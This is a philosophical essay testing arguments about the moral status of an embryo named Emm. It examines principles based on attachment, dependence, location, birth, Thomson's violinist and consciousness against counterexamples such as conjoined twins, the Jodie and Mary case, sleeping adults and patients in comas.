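Life, human DNA and a heartbeat are features that people cite against abortion. Attachment belongs to the other side of the debate. Defenders of abortion need a reason that permits killing Emm without also permitting infanticide. As Korman remarks, one difference between Emm and a newborn springs to mind immediately, which is that Emm is physically attached to Taylor. The argument would be:

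1. Emm is attached to another human.
2. It is seriously wrong to kill something only if it isn't attached to any other human.
3. So it isn't seriously wrong to kill Emm.

Attachment is supposed to remove protection here, so a counterexample has to be someone who is attached and still plainly wrong to kill.

### Wraps, cords and conjoined twins

Korman's first example is a baby tied to her father's chest in a cloth wrap. She is attached to him, but killing her would still be murder. The same is true of a climber roped to her partner.

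People who defend abortion by pointing to attachment mean that Emm is connected to Taylor by living tissue, not by cloth or rope. Korman calls this being "bodily-attached" and revises the principle so that killing something is seriously wrong only if it isn't bodily attached to another human.

His next example is a newborn whose umbilical cord has not been cut. For the first few minutes after birth, the cord connects the baby to the placenta, which is usually still attached to the wall of the womb. Midwives often wait a minute or more before clamping the cord. The attachment would hardly excuse killing the baby during that time, and English judges had rejected that defence by the 1840s.

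A defender might reply that the cord no longer matters once the baby is breathing for herself. That reply doesn't apply to conjoined twins, whose attachment is permanent and often vital. The best-known pair, Chang and Eng Bunker, were born in Siam in 1811, toured the world with a circus, had children, and died within three hours of each other at the age of 63. Shooting Chang would have been murder. The harm to Eng can't explain why, because Eng was attached too, so on this principle killing him wouldn't have been seriously wrong either.

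If Emm is attached to Taylor, then Taylor is also attached to Emm, so the principle implies that killing *Taylor* isn't seriously wrong while she is pregnant. A defender could say that Emm isn't yet a human in the relevant sense, so Taylor isn't attached to another human. But then the defence of abortion would rest on that claim about Emm, and attachment would add nothing to it. A more natural reply is that only Emm needs the other's body, but this replaces attachment with dependence.

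### Dependence and viability

Newborns depend on other people for everything, so dependence in general doesn't remove protection. But anyone with a bottle can feed a newborn, while only Taylor can keep Emm alive. A defender might therefore say it is seriously wrong to kill something only if its survival doesn't depend on one particular person's body.

Suppose a woman is snowed in for a month with her newborn and has no formula. The baby will live only if she breastfeeds him, so he depends on her body alone. It would still be seriously wrong to kill him. Or suppose a man with leukaemia has only one matching bone-marrow donor. Perhaps the donor may refuse to help, but nobody may kill the patient. Tooley's example of conjoined twins who have learned to speak involves attachment as well as dependence. If one twin would die without the other's organs, killing her would still be as wrong as killing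 anyone else.

A fetus is viable once it could survive outside the womb, with or without medical help. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, allowed states to ban most abortions after viability to protect fetal life. Viability is an odd ground of moral status because it depends on the equipment nearby. In 1973, doctors usually put it at about 28 weeks, but babies born at about 21 weeks have since survived. *The ethics of foetal moral status*, an online essay by an opponent of abortion, quotes Peter Singer's example of a woman who is six months pregnant and flies from New York to a remote village in New Guinea. Her fetus is viable when she leaves but not when she arrives, though the flight hasn't changed the fetus itself.

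Viability may still affect what the woman should do. Before viability, the fetus will die if her pregnancy ends, but afterward someone else may be able to take over its care. That is a good reason to treat the two stages differently, even if the fetus has the same moral status in both.

### Location and parthood

Emm is also inside Taylor. In 2016, surgeons in Houston opened a woman's womb when she was about 23 weeks pregnant, lifted most of the fetus out, removed a large tumour from the base of the fetus's spine and put the fetus back. The baby was born about twelve weeks later. If being inside another body removed protection, killing this fetus would have become seriously wrong when the surgeons lifted her out and stopped being so when they put her back. People disagree about what moral status she had, but hardly anyone would say that it changed twice during the operation. *The ethics of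 foetal moral status* makes a similar point about twins its author helped deliver by caesarean. One twin was already out while the other, equally developed, was still in the womb.

These cases don't refute the principle by themselves, since a defender of late abortion could say that killing the fetus wouldn't have been seriously wrong at any point. A strict counterexample needs someone it would indisputably be wrong to kill. In the film *Fantastic Voyage*, a crew of doctors shrinks to microscopic size and travels through a patient's bloodstream. Killing them would be murder even though they are inside another human.

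With artificial wombs, where an embryo or fetus is would no longer depend on how developed it is. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. If such a device could one day support Emm, she would not be inside or attached to anyone, and none of these principles would give a reason to think that killing her was permissible. That wouldn't show that killing her was wrong. Someone who thinks that a six-week embryo has no moral status will think so wherever the embryo is, but will need an argument based on the embryo's own characteristics.

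Another suggestion is that Emm is a *part* of Taylor, as a kidney is. Kingma, in *Were You a Part of Your Mother?*, distinguishes this "parthood view" from the "containment view", on which the pregnant organism merely surrounds the fetus. She argues that philosophers generally assume containment without good reason. In *Lady Parts*, Kingma (2018) argues from topological connectedness that the fetus is a part of the woman until birth. Fetus, cord, placenta and womb form one continuous whole, with no gap or outer surface of the kind that separates a tenant from a house.

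If Kingma is right, "It's part of her body" is literally true, but it supports abortion only with the further premise that it is never seriously wrong to kill a part of someone's body. Kingma sees two ways to reconcile her conclusion with what we believe about organisms. Either one organism can be part of another, or human organisms begin at birth. In the first case, Emm may be both a part of Taylor and an individual with a status of her own, like a twin who shares continuous tissue with her sister. In the second, Emm isn't a human organism yet. That would be a serious problem for anyone who, like Ponnuru, protects embryos because they are human organisms, but even then the important fact would be that Emm isn't a human organism, rather than that she is part of Taylor.

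### Birth and being wanted

Birth changes attachment, location and parthood almost at once, which may be why so many people treat it as decisive. L. W. Sumner called it "a shallow and arbitrary criterion of moral standing", because a baby is so similar just before and just after birth. Warren (1989), in *The Moral Significance of Birth*, accepts this similarity but rejects Sumner's conclusion. She thinks that he and most other philosophers wrongly assume that basic rights can depend only on a being's intrinsic properties, such as its size or mental capacities, when relationships matter too.

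Birth brings the baby into a social world in which people can know her and care for her as an individual. It also allows other people to protect her without doing anything to her mother. Before birth they can't, and Warren describes a 1987 case in which a Washington hospital obtained a court order for a caesarean on Angela Carder, who was dying of cancer. Carder, her family and her doctors all opposed it. The baby died soon after the operation, and Carder died two days later. Warren concludes that a pregnant woman and her fetus, who share one body, can't both have full and equal rights.

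This is a strong argument for a *law* that draws the line at birth, but it is less convincing as an account of the baby's own status. An infant whom nobody knows about has no social relationships, and killing her is still seriously wrong. Warren says only that entering the social world makes it appropriate to treat a newborn *as if* she had a stronger right to life than a fetus, and she accepts that infanticide can be the least tragic choice where poverty or oppression leaves no alternative.

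Warren also writes that pregnancy is the only case in which one human being's organic functioning is inseparable from another's. But conjoined twins are an exception. Chang and Eng lived for decades in what was arguably a single skin, and both were full persons. Warren could answer that the twins shared their body from the start, whereas Taylor's body was hers long before Emm existed. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns who has a claim to the body, so it could justify Taylor in refusing to share hers even if Emm had full moral status.

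Korman also uses the infant whom nobody knows about as a counterexample to the claim that a victim must be wanted. Some societies have in effect accepted that claim. Warren quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead on the Arapesh of New Guinea, among whom the father waited within earshot of the birth. If he called out "Wash it", the family kept the baby. If he said "Do not wash it", the women left the baby where it lay, with the cord uncut. According to Mead, this sometimes happened to a girl whose parents already had several daughters. Few people today would say her father's wishes settled how much she mattered. Poverty may explain why some parents have abandoned newborns, and may even excuse them, but they would need no excuse if the baby didn't matter.

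### Jodie and Mary

Conjoined twins are the clearest counterexample so far to the attachment principle. However, an English court once allowed surgeons to separate a pair even though the operation was certain to kill one twin.

*In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins: Surgical Separation)* (2001), which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2000, concerned twin girls whom the court called Jodie and Mary. The twins shared a pelvis, but each had her own brain, heart, lungs and limbs. Mary's heart and lungs were too weak to keep her alive, and she survived because Jodie's heart pumped blood to both of them through a common artery. The strain would make Jodie's heart fail, probably within three to six months, and then both would die. If surgeons cut the artery, Mary would die within minutes, but Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life. The parents, who were devout Catholics, would not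 agree to kill one daughter to save the other, so the hospital asked the courts for permission to separate the twins.

None of the three appeal judges thought Mary counted for less because she was attached. Older cases had defined a child as born alive if she breathed through her own lungs, without drawing life from a connection with her mother. Lord Justice Ward refused to use this definition against Mary, holding that she was a separate, living child despite her dependence on Jodie. The first judge to hear the case had found that Mary's remaining life would be worth nothing to her, and had compared the operation to withdrawing treatment. Ward replied that every life has equal inherent value. All three appeal judges agreed that cutting into Mary's body was a positive act, so they had to explain how surgeons could lawfully perform an operation that would certainly end the life of a child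 with a full right to life.

The judges' explanations differed. Ward argued that the doctors had duties to both girls and couldn't fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence. If a six-year-old were shooting people in a playground, he argued, it would be lawful to kill the boy to save the others, although he is too young to be guilty of a crime. Mary was likewise killing Jodie through no fault of her own.

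Lord Justice Brooke relied on the defence of necessity. The defence requires that an act is needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and does no harm out of proportion to the harm it avoids. The obstacle was *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors were guilty of murder because they had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The court in that case had asked who could be trusted to judge such a necessity and to compare the value of lives. Brooke thought this worry didn't apply to Mary because she was "self-designated for a very early death".

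Lord Justice Robert Walker also accepted necessity but stressed that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. He thought the operation was in Mary's interests because it would give her a body of her own. Ward seems right to have called that benefit illusory, since she would be dead before she could enjoy it.

The judges treated the danger to Jodie, together with Mary's hopeless prognosis, as an overriding factor. Attachment caused that danger and prevented the surgeons from treating one twin without operating on the other, but it didn't justify the operation. Jodie was just as attached as Mary, so attachment can't explain why the surgeons could sacrifice Mary and not Jodie. Ward limited the ruling to cases in which it is impossible to save X without causing Y's death, Y's survival will inevitably kill X within a short time, and only X could ever live independently. If Jodie's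 heart had been strong enough to keep both girls alive into old age, the ruling wouldn't have covered them, even though they would have been just as attached.

Some people think the judges were wrong. The Catholic Archbishop of Westminster submitted that it is a grave injustice to save one person by a lethal assault on another. But his objection doesn't support the attachment principle either, since he thought Mary kept her full protection. Surgeons separated the twins that November, and Mary died and Jodie survived.

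Walker warned against applying the case to abortion, because English law doesn't regard a fetus as a human being until it is fully delivered. Morally, the nearest parallel would be a pregnancy that was going to kill both the woman and the fetus, but Taylor's pregnancy threatens nobody's life.

### Thomson's violinist

Ward also observed that Mary "uses Jodie's heart and lungs". He mentioned this to explain the danger to Jodie, but it raises a separate question about how far one person may use another's body to stay alive. That question is central to the best-known philosophical defence of abortion, which people sometimes confuse with the argument from attachment.

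Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person from conception. She asks you to imagine waking up back to back in bed with a famous, unconscious violinist. His kidneys are failing, and only you have the right blood type to help. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will recover in nine months, but if you unplug yourself sooner, he will die. Thomson thinks that staying would be very kind but is not morally required.

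The violinist is a counterexample to the attachment principle. He is attached to you and depends on you, but anyone else who cut his throat would be a murderer. Thomson adds that if he survived being unplugged, you would have no right to cut his throat yourself. His moral status is the same before, during and after the attachment. The attachment raises the question of what *you* owe him, and in particular whether you must keep letting him use your kidneys.

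Refuting the attachment principle does not refute Thomson's argument. The principle is about whether killing someone is seriously wrong, regardless of who does it or how. Thomson's claim also depends on whose body is keeping the victim alive, and on whether that person withdraws support or cuts the victim's throat. The baby in the wrap, the newborn still attached to her umbilical cord and Chang Bunker show that attached people keep their general protection against being killed. Thomson agrees, and denies only that this protection includes a right to use someone else's organs.

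The violinist case can serve as either a counterexample or an analogy. Korman, who retells the story with new characters, uses it as a counterexample to the principle that anyone with a right to life has a right to whatever she needs to live. Thomson also argues against that principle with the example of a patient who will die unless the actor Henry Fonda lays his hand on her brow. The patient has a right to life but no right to make him fly across the country. Neither case has to resemble pregnancy to be a counterexample. Thomson concludes that the right to life is a right not to be killed *unjustly*, and that opponents of abortion still have to show that abortion is unjust.

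This doesn't yet show that Taylor may have an abortion. Boonin (1997) describes the further step as an argument by analogy, in which continuing a pregnancy is like generously making a considerable sacrifice to give another person what they need but have no right to, and ending one is like declining to do so. If the argument rests on this analogy, differences between the cases matter. Some critics say that unplugging the violinist lets him die whereas abortion kills, and others that Emm is Taylor's own child and not a stranger. Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), which shares its title with Thomson's article, answers sixteen objections.

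Perhaps the most important objection, at least for Taylor, concerns responsibility. Kidnappers forced the violinist on you, but Taylor chose to have sex, knowing that condoms sometimes break. She is partly responsible for Emm's being there, so perhaps Emm has a right to her help that the violinist lacks. If so, Thomson's analogy may work for pregnancies caused by rape but not for typical pregnancies.

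Thomson anticipated the objection. She argues that a burglar who climbs in through a window you opened doesn't gain a right to stay just because you knew burglars exist. She also imagines "people-seeds" that drift through the air and take root in carpets. You don't want children, so you cover your windows with the finest mesh you can buy, but one screen has a flaw and a seed gets in. Thomson says the person-plant has no right to your house, even though you could have lived with sealed windows or bare floors. Taylor's broken condom is much like the faulty screen.

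The burglar isn't a convincing comparison, because opening the window didn't make him need your house. If you run someone over and he then needs your blood, you seem to owe him more than a passer-by does, even if you were driving carefully. The people-seeds are closer to pregnancy, but the example is so strange that many readers won't trust their reactions to it.

Boonin replies by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. The driver is responsible for his victim's being in need, since the victim would otherwise have been well. Taylor is responsible for Emm's *existing*, but she couldn't have made Emm exist without Emm needing a womb. Boonin imagines a doctor who once saved the violinist's life with the only available drug, knowing that it might damage his kidneys years later. Without the doctor, the violinist wouldn't be alive to need anyone's kidneys, but the doctor doesn't seem to owe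 the violinist the use of his own.

A critic can answer that the doctor rescued someone who was already dying, whereas parents bring a helpless being into existence, and we hold them responsible for this. A father usually has to support his child even if his contraception failed, but he owes the child money and care, not his organs. Warren points out that once a child is born, no parent can be legally forced to have surgery, even to save the child's life. The critic may say that the father would still be morally wrong to refuse, or that refusing a kidney merely lets the child die. A father who has already given a kidney can't demand it back, but Thomson's defenders can reply that Taylor has given no organ away, because her womb is still part of her body.

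## Being conscious at the time of the killing

Thomson's violinist is unconscious for the whole of her story, and no reader thinks this would excuse a stranger who cut his throat. The detail plays no part in her argument, but it is a problem for a different defence of abortion, which starts from the fact that Emm has no experiences:

1. Emm isn't conscious.
2. It is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is conscious.
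3. So it isn't seriously wrong to kill Emm.

A being is conscious if it is having experiences. Korman points out that his earlier counterexamples don't work against this argument, because the unwanted newborn, the baby in the wrap and the conjoined twins are all conscious. It is also easier to see why consciousness might matter than why a heartbeat might. Nobis and Grob imagine someone who is born unconscious and dies without ever having an experience. They say that nothing bad ever happened to that individual, whatever happened to the body, because there was never anyone there.

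### Sleep, sedation and anaesthesia

Korman's counterexamples to the second premise are ordinary adults in deep, dreamless sleep or under heavy sedation. They aren't conscious, but killing one of them is as bad as killing anyone else.

The sleep has to be dreamless because a dream is an experience. People who wake from apparently dreamless sleep sometimes report that something was going through their minds, so general anaesthesia is a safer example. An even safer one is a patient whose circulation surgeons have stopped while they repair her aorta, since her brain normally shows no electrical activity during that time. Her friends' grief can't fully explain why killing her would be wrong, because it would still be wrong if she had no friends.

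People who think minds are what matter have no reason to defend the premise. In *Reply to Christopher Kaczor on Abortion*, Nobis and Dudley imagine someone who wakes from a nap to find his housemate has sold all his belongings. The housemate says that an unconscious person no longer exists and so has no use for them. The right to one's belongings is presumably weaker than the right to life, yet it clearly lasts through a nap. They conclude that a conscious being need not be conscious all the time. They then need to explain why the sleeper is a conscious being and Emm isn't.

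### When consciousness begins

The first premise, that Emm isn't conscious, is much less doubtful than the second, although nobody can observe consciousness in a fetus directly. Korman says that Emm won't be conscious until five months into the pregnancy at the earliest, while Nobis and Grob say three or four months. Scientists' estimates vary far more, partly because they disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for consciousness.

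Many theories tie consciousness to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, deep inside the brain, and *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* dates the connections between the two to around week 25 of pregnancy, as doctors count it. The narrative review *Fetal Pain* describes an influential 2005 article that placed the point when these connections start working, and so when pain first becomes possible, at 29 to 30 weeks. The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire once argued that real pain takes about twelve months of development *after* birth. Bayne and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, think recent research favours an earlier start for consciousness, at or shortly after birth and possibly in the last three months of pregnancy.

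Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, argue that consciousness depends on two structures in the upper brainstem, not on the cortex, which develops much later. One is a network that keeps the rest of the brain awake, and the other, the periaqueductal grey, makes experience feel pleasant or unpleasant. Part of their evidence is that some children born without cerebral hemispheres respond to pain, recognise familiar people and prefer certain music. But they find no behavioural sign of mental activity in fetuses before week 12 and only weak evidence from weeks 12 to 15. The evidence becomes much better between weeks 23 and 28, though they still consider it too weak for a strong claim. Their best estimate is that consciousness arises in the third trimester.

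Fetal behaviour is hard to interpret. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* (Reissland, 2026) describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered kale or carrot. On ultrasound scans, fetuses exposed to bitter kale more often made a face that looked like crying, and those exposed to carrot more often made one that looked like laughing. The kale group made the crying face less often at 36 weeks than at 32, which Reissland takes as a sign that the expression wasn't a reflex. This is weak evidence, since simple reflexes also fade with repetition, even in sea slugs. Reissland accepts that telling reflexes from intentional actions remains the fundamental challenge.

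Other findings are a reason to be cautious when interpreting fetal facial expressions. In slides on a 2022 review by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, Fitzgerald reports that before 33 weeks, premature babies move and grimace in the same way whether someone pricks their heel or touches it lightly.

For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked people at two scientific conferences when consciousness first develops. Of the 247 who answered, 13% said before 24 weeks of pregnancy, 44% said later in pregnancy, 10% said at birth and 19% said after birth. The rest were agnostic or gave another answer. Only about a fifth of those registered for the conferences took part, and a poll of opinions isn't evidence about brains. A fifth of the respondents thought some plants are conscious, which suggests that respondents disagreed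 partly about what consciousness is.

The premise about Emm is therefore well supported. She is at eight weeks by the doctors' count, and even a theory that locates consciousness in the brainstem, which develops early, gives no reason to think she feels anything. The same is true of the embryo or fetus in most abortions, which also take place early in pregnancy.

Late estimates of when consciousness begins are a bigger problem for the argument than early ones. If consciousness begins some months after birth, newborns aren't conscious, and the second premise implies that killing them isn't seriously wrong. Most people are far more confident that killing a newborn is wrong than they are of any theory about when consciousness begins.

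A fetus with a working brain might also be asleep until birth. The neuroscientist Daniel Bor has argued that chemicals from the placenta keep the fetus sedated, so it can't feel pain. *The fetal pain paradox* disputes this, arguing that the chemicals act as an anaesthetic only in artificially high doses and that fetuses can be roused.

*Thinking Clearly About Consciousness and Abortion*, a column from the National Catholic Bioethics Center (NCBC), responds to Bor with the example of a murder. Doctors have put a businessman into a coma to help him recover from a car crash, and a competitor kills him. At the trial, the competitor argues that his victim couldn't feel pain. This defence is absurd, but the example doesn't refute Bor's stated conclusion, which was only that *pain* gives no reason to restrict abortion until very late in pregnancy. Even so, if Bor is right about the placenta, a fetus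 a week before birth is in much the same state as the sedated man, and her being asleep is no better an excuse for killing her than his coma was for killing him.

### An intact capacity for consciousness

Unlike Emm, the sleeper can wake up, because her brain has everything it needs to produce experiences. A defender of abortion could therefore say that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim has an intact *capacity* for consciousness. This criterion would protect people who are asleep, and probably most people under sedation, but not Emm.

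Christopher Kaczor, a philosopher who opposes abortion, objects that a knocked-out boxer's brain can't support consciousness, yet she surely still has a right to life. Nobis and Dudley reply with the story of the nap, but someone napping still has the capacity that Kaczor thinks the boxer has lost. A better reply would be that the punch has only blocked her capacity for a minute, as a blown fuse stops a lamp without damaging it.

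This reply doesn't apply to a patient whose brain is too damaged to support consciousness. Suppose a crash has torn the network in Ben's brainstem that keeps the rest of his brain awake. No alarm or drug can rouse him. The damaged fibres will slowly grow back, and his doctors know that in two months he will wake up and go home to his family. Real doctors could rarely be so certain, but killing Ben during those two months would clearly be about as bad as killing him the day before the crash. So killing someone can be this bad even when they have no intact capacity for consciousness.

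One could say that Ben still has a capacity for consciousness in a wider sense, because he can recover the ability he has lost. But Emm can *develop* that ability, and her body is already building the brain she needs. Anyone who thinks being able to recover it is enough for Ben has to explain why being able to develop it isn't enough for Emm. The natural answer is that Ben has been conscious before.

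### Having been conscious in the past

This answer changes *when* the victim must be conscious. Let W(a, t) mean that killing a at time t is seriously wrong, and C(a, t) that a is conscious at t. The symbol ∃ means "there is". The original principle and its replacement are:

- Present consciousness: ∀a ∀t (W(a, t) → C(a, t))
- Present or past consciousness: ∀a ∀t (W(a, t) → ∃t′ ≤ t C(a, t′))

The new condition is easier to meet, so the principle permits fewer killings and is harder to refute. The sleeper, the boxer and Ben all meet it, but Emm doesn't, because she has never been conscious.

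A counterexample must therefore be someone who has never been conscious but whom it would still be seriously wrong to kill. Suppose Ada was born with the same damage that Ben suffered in his crash. Nurses have cared for her for twenty years, and she has grown up without ever having an experience. Someone smothers her the night before a surgeon would have repaired the damage and she would have woken up. She would have had to learn everything from the beginning, but she would have been able to.

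Many people will think this is about as bad as killing Ben. Others will reasonably be less sure, because Ada's life is so unlike any we know. It is also hard to picture her without imagining a young woman who is merely asleep. Someone who thinks embryos have no moral status because they have never been conscious can consistently say the same about Ada.

Newborns may be a less exotic case. If consciousness begins some time after birth, as some theorists hold, every newborn is for a while a human being who has never been conscious but soon will be. Kaczor raises the case of premature newborns, and Nobis and Dudley reply that if such babies have never been conscious, he has only assumed that killing them is wrong. They add that such a baby, unlike a fetus, no longer depends on one particular person's body. That is true, but it affects what the mother owes the baby, not whether the baby has a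 moral status of her own.

Their first reply is stronger. Wertheimer found almost complete agreement about newborns, but the people he spoke to presumably assumed that newborns can feel. Perhaps some would change their minds if they learned that newborns can't, but most parents would hardly think it had been fine to kill their daughter until a particular day in her second month.

It also isn't obvious why having had experiences in the past should protect anyone now, since those experiences are over. If Ben's past matters, it is probably because some effect of it remains.

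### Desires that last through sleep

David Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* distinguishes *occurrent* desires, which are in someone's mind at the moment, from *dispositional* desires, which she has even when she isn't thinking about them. A woman who has surgery on Thursday and wants to see her daughter married on Saturday still wants this while she is under anaesthetic, just as salt is soluble while it is still in the jar. On Boonin's view, our right to life depends on our present desires about our future, including dispositional ones.

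Boonin's theory also allows for desires that are mistaken or incomplete. A severely depressed teenager may sincerely want to die, so Boonin asks what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly. This also helps with newborns, who have no idea of the future but do want warmth and milk, and whose futures contain plenty of both. Emm has never wanted anything, so Emm has no desire that could be corrected or could last through sleep.

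Standing desires make it wrong to kill the sleeper and the anaesthetised patient, and also Ben, as long as the parts of his brain that store his plans and attachments are undamaged. They also explain why his past matters, since his years of conscious life have given him desires that killing him would frustrate.

Suppose the crash has destroyed those parts as well. When the tissue has healed, Ben will be a healthy man with no memories and none of his old attachments. Killing him in the meantime still seems very wrong. Boonin could reply that Ben would keep some simple desires, such as a liking for warmth and a dislike of pain. If we stipulate that even these have to form anew, that judgment becomes less certain. Some people will say that the old Ben died in the crash and that somebody else will wake up in his body. Those who think that he survived, and that killing him is still as bad as killing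 anyone else, can't appeal to his desires, because he currently has none. They will probably point to the life he would have after he wakes.

### Going to be conscious

Ada and the second version of Ben will both be conscious later. Another possible revision, then, is that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim is, has been or will be conscious. However, "will be" is ambiguous. Ada will be conscious tomorrow if nobody kills her, but if someone smothers her tonight, she never will be.

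On one reading, it is enough that the victim would become conscious if nobody interfered. Ada then qualifies, but so does Emm. Kaczor raises this objection to the appeal to a sleeper's later awakening. Nobis and Dudley answer that the two cases differ because the sleeper will wake as the same person who fell asleep. Like McMahan, they hold that each of us is essentially a being with a mind, so an early embryo isn't yet one of us. On this view, Emm herself will never be conscious. Her body will become someone's body, but that person won't exist until the mind does.

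This answer separates both Emm and Ada from the sleeper, because nobody has existed in either of their bodies yet. Anyone who relies on this answer has to accept that smothering Ada kills a human organism but robs no person of her life. People who find that conclusion harder to believe than McMahan's theory of identity will reject the theory.

The NCBC column considers a similar reply, that a comatose man's consciousness is only dormant, whereas in an early embryo there is "nobody home". It answers that an embryo will develop memories and awareness because she is already a very small human being. But the column bases her value on her humanity, and it would protect her even if she were never going to be conscious. The argument therefore doesn't depend on her future consciousness, and it reduces to the claim that killing any human organism is seriously wrong.

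### Harman's Ever Conscious View

On the other reading, the victim must *actually* be conscious at some time. Elizabeth Harman has built a theory of moral status on this idea, which she calls the Ever Conscious View. Lovering (2011), in *The Ever Conscious View*, quotes her definition. In symbols, with S(a, t) for "a has moral status at t" and L(a, t) for "a is alive at t", it is:

S(a, t) ↔ L(a, t) ∧ ∃t′ C(a, t′)

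The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and". A being therefore has moral status whenever it is alive, provided it is conscious at some point in its life. An embryo that will grow up already has moral status, but one that will die in an early abortion has none because it will never be conscious.

Harman argues that this explains three common beliefs that otherwise seem to conflict. The first is that a couple who plan to have a child can appropriately love the fetus before it is conscious. The second is that a woman who plans to give birth but drinks heavily early in pregnancy wrongs the fetus. The third is that the death of an early fetus in an abortion is morally insignificant.

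Lovering replies that opponents of abortion don't share the third belief, and that the second can be explained another way. The drinking may be wrong because it harms the conscious child the fetus will become, whatever the fetus's own status. He also suggests that the parents' care could give a fetus some moral status, which would explain why their love is appropriate and why they wouldn't feel the same about an embryo that nobody wants.

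His main objection concerns two early fetuses that are alike except that one woman will carry hers to term and the other will have an abortion. On Harman's view, only the first fetus has moral status. But Harman also says that moral status depends only on a thing's *intrinsic* properties, meaning what it is like in itself. Both fetuses have what she calls the plans to become conscious within them, and they differ only in what other people are going to do.

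Harman could escape the inconsistency by giving up the claim about intrinsic properties, which Lovering himself rejects. But her view would still imply that the act of killing helps to determine whether the victim had moral status, which is hard to accept in Ada's case. Ada would have had moral status all along if the killer stayed at home and she woke up, but not if he smothered her before she was ever conscious. Her moral status therefore couldn't protect her from being killed, because killing her would ensure that she never had it. Harman may be content with this result for early abortion, since she wants to explain why a woman may choose either way, but her view can't explain why it would be wrong to kill Ada.

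Harman's view also gives moral status to people who will never be conscious again, because they once were. Lovering imagines a hospital fire in which Jones can save either a nurse or a patient in an irreversible coma. If the two have equal status, he should toss a coin, which is absurd. Harman's definition doesn't imply that they are equal, and she could accept that moral status comes in degrees. She would then have to explain why the nurse has more, and the obvious answer is that the nurse can still have experiences.

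### Karen Quinlan and the permanent loss of consciousness

Marquis uses a real patient of this kind against Joel Feinberg's attempt to base rights on psychological traits such as consciousness and a stake in one's own future. Marquis first points out that we speak of the rights of the temporarily unconscious. This is a good objection to the claim that people have rights only while they are conscious. But most of the traits on Feinberg's list last through sleep. A patient under anaesthetic still has plans and a stake in her future, so a charitable reader can take Feinberg to mean standing traits of the kind Boonin describes.

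Marquis's other example is Karen Ann Quinlan, who collapsed in 1975 at age 21 and never regained consciousness. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed her father to have her ventilator removed, based on her right to privacy. She kept breathing without it and lived until 1985. Marquis argues that having rights can't depend on being conscious, since the court recognised a right in someone known to be permanently unconscious.

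The Quinlan case is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a court's ruling is evidence of what the law recognises, not of moral status. The right was also a right to be free of treatment that she could no longer refuse for herself. The court may have been respecting the person Quinlan had been, just as we honour the wills of the dead without thinking that they can still be killed. Her right to have the ventilator removed gives no reason to think that killing her would have been as bad as killing the nurse.

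Marquis then considers a looser requirement, on which a being can have rights unless it would *never in its natural history* have the relevant mental traits. Quinlan and people who are asleep can have rights on this view, but so can fetuses, so Feinberg can't use it to defend abortion. The requirement avoids the problem with Harman's view because Ada's natural history includes waking up, even if a killer prevents it. Marquis's own theory, based on the loss of a valuable future, also depends on what the victim would have had.

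Nobis and Grob take a different view of patients like Quinlan. They think it is wrong to kill adults and babies because they are conscious and have feelings, and because their lives can go better or worse for them. They argue that death can no longer harm someone who has completely and permanently lost consciousness, so it may be acceptable to let her die, and perhaps even to kill her. They compare going into a permanent coma to dying, since most people who hope for a life after death hope that their consciousness will continue, with or without their old body.

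This account explains the difference between Ben and Quinlan well. Both are unconscious and cannot be woken, but killing Ben deprives him of the rest of his conscious life, while Quinlan had none left to lose. People who believe that a human organism has full moral status until it dies will disagree, but many of them accept that a permanent coma takes away nearly everything the person valued.

Nobis and Grob argue that if people end when their consciousness permanently ends, they don't yet exist before it begins. The inference is weaker than it looks because Quinlan had lost consciousness permanently, while Emm, like Ben, lacks it only temporarily. A heart that has stopped for ever differs in the same way from one that hasn't started. The argument also needs the claim that a mind has to exist before anyone can lose a future. This claim concerns the victim's history, and the cases of the sleeper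 and Ben don't test it because both have been conscious before.

The sleeping adult refutes the principle most people have in mind when they say that Emm "isn't even conscious", but someone can still hold that Emm lacks full moral status because her brain can't yet produce experiences, or because it never has. Ben is a problem for the view about present capacity. Ada is a problem for the view about past experience, but only for readers who are sure that it would be wrong to smother her.

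## Having the capacity for consciousness

The *capacity* for consciousness, which a sleeper keeps all night, is a better candidate than consciousness itself. If this capacity is necessary for protection, killing Emm isn't seriously wrong, because her brain can't yet produce experiences. If it is sufficient, it supports an argument against late abortions:

1. A fetus in the last weeks of pregnancy has the capacity for consciousness.
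2. It is always seriously wrong to kill something that has the capacity for consciousness.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill a fetus in the last weeks of pregnancy.

The first premise is plausible, although some researchers think consciousness begins at birth or later. The second premise covers a great many animals.

### Mice, fish and insects

Mice can see and smell, and they feel pain. Few scientists doubt that they have experiences. Suppose a man kills a mouse every week to feed his pet python. Some people think he shouldn't keep a python, but hardly anyone thinks he is as bad as a serial killer. The python's hunger doesn't explain the difference, since nobody may kill a person to feed a pet.

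Fish raise the same problem on a larger scale. By published estimates, people catch more than a trillion wild fish a year. If fish have experiences and the principle is true, the fishing industry does more wrong every year than all the wars in history. Insects are a weaker counterexample, because a defender of the principle can deny that they have experiences. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers says it is controversial whether insects are conscious, though he thinks that if they are, they very plausibly feel pain.

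Tom Regan would have rejected the usual verdict about the mice. He held that every "subject of a life" has the same inherent value, whether human or not. A subject of a life has beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of its own future, and Regan was confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify. Even he didn't accept the principle as it stands, because being a subject of a life requires more than having experiences. He also allowed an exception that surprised many of his readers. If a lifeboat carrying four people and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard, he thought it should be the dog, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would.

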